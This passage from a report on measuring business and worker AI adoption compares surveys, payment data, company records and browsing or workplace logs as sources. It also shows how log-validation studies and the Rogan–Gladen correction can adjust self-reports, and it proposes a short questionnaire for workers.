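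The same method would have helped in autumn 2026, when the BTOS began to refer to "Super Intelligence" and more firms ticked "do not know". Showing half the firms the old term, "AI", would have shown whether the new name caused the increase.

Regular questions also help continuity. Goldschlag proposes including AI questions in the Annual Business Survey every year, instead of only in some years. A core set would stay fixed, with extra questions added occasionally. The survey covers 300,000 to 850,000 businesses, depending on the year, but its answers are about two years old when published. Goldschlag therefore also proposes running the AI supplement to the faster BTOS more often.

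### What records of payment and use leave out

Records don't depend on what people count as AI, but each kind covers only part of their AI use. The table shows how five situations at an imaginary design firm would appear in three kinds of record.

| At the design firm | Payments to AI companies | AI company's own records | Browser logs on work computers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff use a chatbot the firm pays for | Yes | Yes | Yes |
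| An assistant uses a free chatbot app on a personal phone | No | Yes, but not linked to the firm | No |
| Staff use the AI included in their office software | Usually not | Yes, if the software company keeps such records | Perhaps |
| The accounting package reads invoices with AI | No | Perhaps, as use by the accounting company | No |
| The firm pays for a chatbot that nobody opens | Yes | As a customer, but not as use | No |

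A survey of payments would count the firm even if only the last row were true, but would miss it if only the middle three rows were true.

In December 2025, 46.6% of businesses on Ramp's spending platform paid for AI, including 36.8% that paid OpenAI and 4.3% that paid Google. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, warns that the Google figure is probably too low, because many businesses can use Gemini at no extra charge through their Google Workspace plans. If Google started to charge for Gemini separately, its share would jump without any change in use.

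Ramp's customers also differ from other businesses, and Goldschlag argues that their payments can't show national trends without proper reweighting. Weights can adjust for a firm's size and sector, but they can't easily adjust for its willingness to try new financial software, and firms willing to do that may well be more willing to try AI. Goldschlag also argues that a private company can stop publishing its data whenever it no longer finds this profitable.

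An official question on AI spending would reach a more representative sample. Goldschlag reports that the Census Bureau's Annual Integrated Economic Survey is due to ask about AI expenses for 2025 across a broad set of sectors. Spending amounts would distinguish a café with one chatbot subscription from an insurer that spends millions, which a yes-or-no question can't do. The results will take a while, though, since the survey's latest available figures as of mid-2026 were for 2023.

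Firms may also struggle to say how much they spend on AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* (2025) recommends counting one-off purchases, subscriptions and the cost of AI that firms develop themselves. It warns that AI spending will become harder to separate from other software spending as suppliers build machine learning into existing products. If a firm pays $30 a month per person for office software with an AI assistant, its accountant could report nothing, the full $30 or a guess at the assistant's share.

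The comments propose keeping a question on total software spending and testing more detailed questions about, for example, spending on chatbots and on access to other companies' models. They also propose asking firms to list the AI software they bought, which could be the most useful addition because it would show what firms had included in their totals.

AI companies have the most detailed records of what people do with their products, but a single company's records exclude its competitors' customers and everyone who doesn't use AI. The number of accounts can also differ from the number of people, since someone with a work account and a personal one may appear twice, while a team that shares a login appears once. Goldschlag wants the companies to adopt a standard method for turning conversations into task data, and to share lists of business customers with statistical agencies under strict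 privacy rules. The agencies could match those customers to their own records to identify each customer's industry, which the AI companies are unlikely to know.

Such a match could also help find false noes in the BTOS. A firm that answered "no" deserves a follow-up call if its paid account was active during the two weeks the survey covered. The match couldn't identify false yeses, because a firm missing from the list might use a free tool.

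Browsing records cover several companies' AI tools and include non-users. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) used data on US households' browsing from the research company Comscore. It explains that these data show what a household did online before and after it started using AI, which AI companies' records mostly can't show. But the browsing data cover particular machines, which several people may share.

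The main weakness of browsing records is incomplete coverage. The data Chapekis and colleagues analysed left out mobile apps and most work devices, so a worker who uses a chatbot only on an office computer could look like a non-user.

Workplace logs fill that gap, but only for tools that the employer can monitor. They are better at revealing changes that people don't notice. *Evolving with AI* (2026) compared developers' survey answers with logs from their programming software. Developers who used AI typed and deleted significantly more than those who didn't. Yet when asked how often they switched between tasks or windows, 53% reported no change, and many answers about editing effort were also neutral. These logs still leave out developers who ask a chatbot for help on a phone, and employees who know they are monitored have a reason to use their phones instead.

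### Comparing people's answers with their own logs

The best way to find out how often people answer wrongly is to compare their answers with records of what they did. Only a few studies of AI have done this, and most of those measured how much people use AI or what they use it for.

*Most people rarely use AI* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which Emily McKinley and colleagues collected up to 90 days of browsing history from 499 students and 455 members of the public. AI sites made up 1% of the students' website visits and 0.44% of the public's. The members of the public also estimated how often they used AI, and their estimates correlated only moderately with their browsing. Some of the mismatch may be because the records covered only Chrome and no mobile apps. A long conversation with a chatbot might also count as very few visits.

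Full chat histories avoid that last problem. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) searched about 140,000 messages that 52 people had sent to chatbots for requests for a judgment or decision about a personal matter, such as whether to leave a job. Participants underestimated how often they made these requests, and many were surprised when they saw the analysis. People may well remember using a chatbot but not what they asked it.

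Errors in self-reported use of older technologies also depend on what people are asked. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) cites research in which Facebook users overestimated their time on the site but underestimated their number of visits. Knowing how to correct answers about hours is therefore little help in correcting answers about visits.

Sehgal and colleagues found the largest gap between survey answers and logs. In their survey of Prolific participants, 11% said they had ever used AI to help complete a study, while ChatGPT histories showed that 68% of another group had done so. The groups are not directly comparable, because everyone in the second group used ChatGPT at least weekly, compared with about 63% of the people surveyed. But if weekly users in the survey had behaved like those who shared their histories, at least 43% of everyone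 surveyed would have used AI this way, and at most about a quarter of those users would have admitted it.

That is probably too pessimistic. The 408 people who shared their histories had completed 712,930 studies, or nearly 1,750 each. An AI classifier labeled which of these studies involved help from ChatGPT. If it wrongly flagged only one study in 2,000, more than half of the people who had completed 1,750 studies without any help would still appear to have used AI at least once. The classifier agreed fairly well with human reviewers, but they checked only 100 studies, too few to rule out an error rate that low.

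Forgetting could explain much of the remaining gap. The histories covered more than three years, and only 13.5% of the group had used ChatGPT on at least 2% of their studies. Someone who asked it one question in 2023 could honestly answer no in 2026. The finding that AI helped with about 1% of all studies is much more secure, since an error of one in 2,000 would hardly change it. A comparison of answers and logs should cover a short period, such as two weeks, so that people forget less and the classifier has fewer chances to make a mistake.

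None of these studies provides both error rates for an ordinary question about AI use. Estimating how often users and non-users say yes requires logs from both groups. Sehgal and colleagues recruited only regular ChatGPT users for the part with logs. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) also covered only active users, collecting complete histories from 1,252 of them in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Still, its success in collecting these histories suggests that many people will share such records.

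AI companies could run larger comparisons. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) gave a short survey to people on the ChatGPT website and linked their answers to their conversations. A company could use the same method to ask whether people had used its chatbot for work in the last two weeks. This would be a cheap way to find false noes, but it would reveal little about false yeses, since people who have never used the product don't visit the site.

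### Using a small study to correct a large survey

A study of a few hundred people can correct a survey of many thousands if it includes both users and non-users. Suppose that 40% of the 20,000 people in a survey say they used a particular chatbot in the last two weeks. The researchers pick 400 of them at random and obtain complete logs for the same fortnight, with these invented results:

| | Logs show use | Logs show no use | Total |
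| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Said yes | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| Said no | 60 | 180 | 240 |
| Total | 212 | 188 | 400 |

Of the 212 real users, 152 (72%) said yes, as did eight of the 188 non-users (4%). Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with these two rates raises the survey's estimate from 40% to 53%.

The corrected rate has a margin of error of about four percentage points, almost all of it from the small study. The original estimate of 40% had a margin of less than one point but was 13 points too low.

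The error rates can also correct next year's survey, provided people still answer in the same way. If 50% say yes next year, the corrected rate is 68%. The share of noes that are false would rise from 25% this year (60 out of 240) to 38%, because more of the population would be users. Applying this year's shares of correct yeses and false noes to next year's answers would give a rate of only 60%.

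Young and old people may have different error rates, so the study needs enough people in both groups to correct each group's rate of AI use separately. Four hundred people are enough for one national correction but not for separate corrections for twenty industries.

The logs also have to match the question. If the survey asks about any chatbot but the logs cover only ChatGPT, a truthful yes from someone who uses only Claude will look false. This is a serious problem because 76.5% of the people who shared their ChatGPT histories with Sehgal and colleagues used another AI service more than once a month. A question about one named product is easier to check against logs, and the result is a guide to how people answer broader questions.

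People who agree to share their logs may differ from those who refuse. Someone who hides their AI use has a good reason to refuse, so the study would undercount people who wrongly say they don't use AI. Sehgal and colleagues partly checked for this by asking 767 people who had already shared their chat histories to share their Prolific records too. The 425 who agreed used ChatGPT about as much each day as those who declined. This is reassuring about the second request, but the check couldn't cover people who had refused to share their chats in the first place.

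### A short questionnaire for workers

Both Goldschlag and the Foundation for American Innovation want AI questions in the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey of US households used to calculate the unemployment rate. The foundation's draft questions would ask each month whether people used generative AI for work in the past month, how often, and whether their employer provides it. Researchers would then have data on AI use and employment for the same people. Some answers may be wrong because household members can answer for one another, and a husband may not know whether his wife uses a chatbot at the office.

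Goldschlag would also ask about AI in a monthly survey of employers that counts hires and layoffs. The foundation would give that survey low priority, mainly because only 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete it each month and detailed questions about their workers' occupations and pay would burden them. This objection is weaker for a single question about whether the business uses AI.

A yearly supplement in the foundation's draft asks which types of generative AI people have used, including features inside other software. But the question has no reference period, and it doesn't ask whether people knew that a feature was AI. The questionnaire below fills both gaps, and all its questions cover work in the last two weeks.

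| Question | Answers |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Did you use a tool that you knew was AI for any of these tasks? | Writing or editing; finding or summarising information; translating; making images, sound or video; writing code; something else (please describe); none; not sure |
| 2. If so, on how many days? | 1; 2–4; 5–9; 10 or more |
| 3. Which app or website did you use most? | Open answer |
| 4. Did you use any of these features, whether or not you think of them as AI? | Suggested sentences in email; automatic meeting notes; a written summary above search results; software that reads invoices. For each: yes; no; not sure |
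| 5. For each feature you used, did you think of it as AI at the time? | Yes; no; not sure |
| 6. On how many days did you use each feature? | 1; 2–4; 5–9; 10 or more |

Question 1 comes first so that the list of features doesn't change people's idea of AI before they answer. For the same reason, an online form shouldn't let them go back and change their answer. Question 3 lets analysts check the yes answers. Question 5 determines how to count someone who learns only from the questionnaire that a familiar feature is AI.

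A bookkeeper who uses no AI except invoice-reading software, and doesn't realize that it is AI, would tick "none" in question 1, "yes" in question 4 and "no" in question 5, which indicates unnoticed use. A colleague who knew at the time that automatic meeting notes were AI, but forgot about them until question 4, would have given a false "no" to question 1.

Suppose 400 out of 1,000 workers report a task in question 1. Another 60 report only features they knew were AI, and another 180 report only features they didn't think of as AI. Knowing use is then 40% before the reminder and 46% after it, and the total including unnoticed use is 64%. Each figure needs its own label. The 40% figure is the best one to track over time, because the list of features in question 4 will need to change more often than the tasks in question 1.

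The feature list can still produce errors. People may tick invoice software that, in some cases, follows fixed rules and contains no AI, or search summaries that they only scrolled past. Cognitive interviews could show how often these answers need a follow-up question, as long as they include both people who use AI and people who don't.
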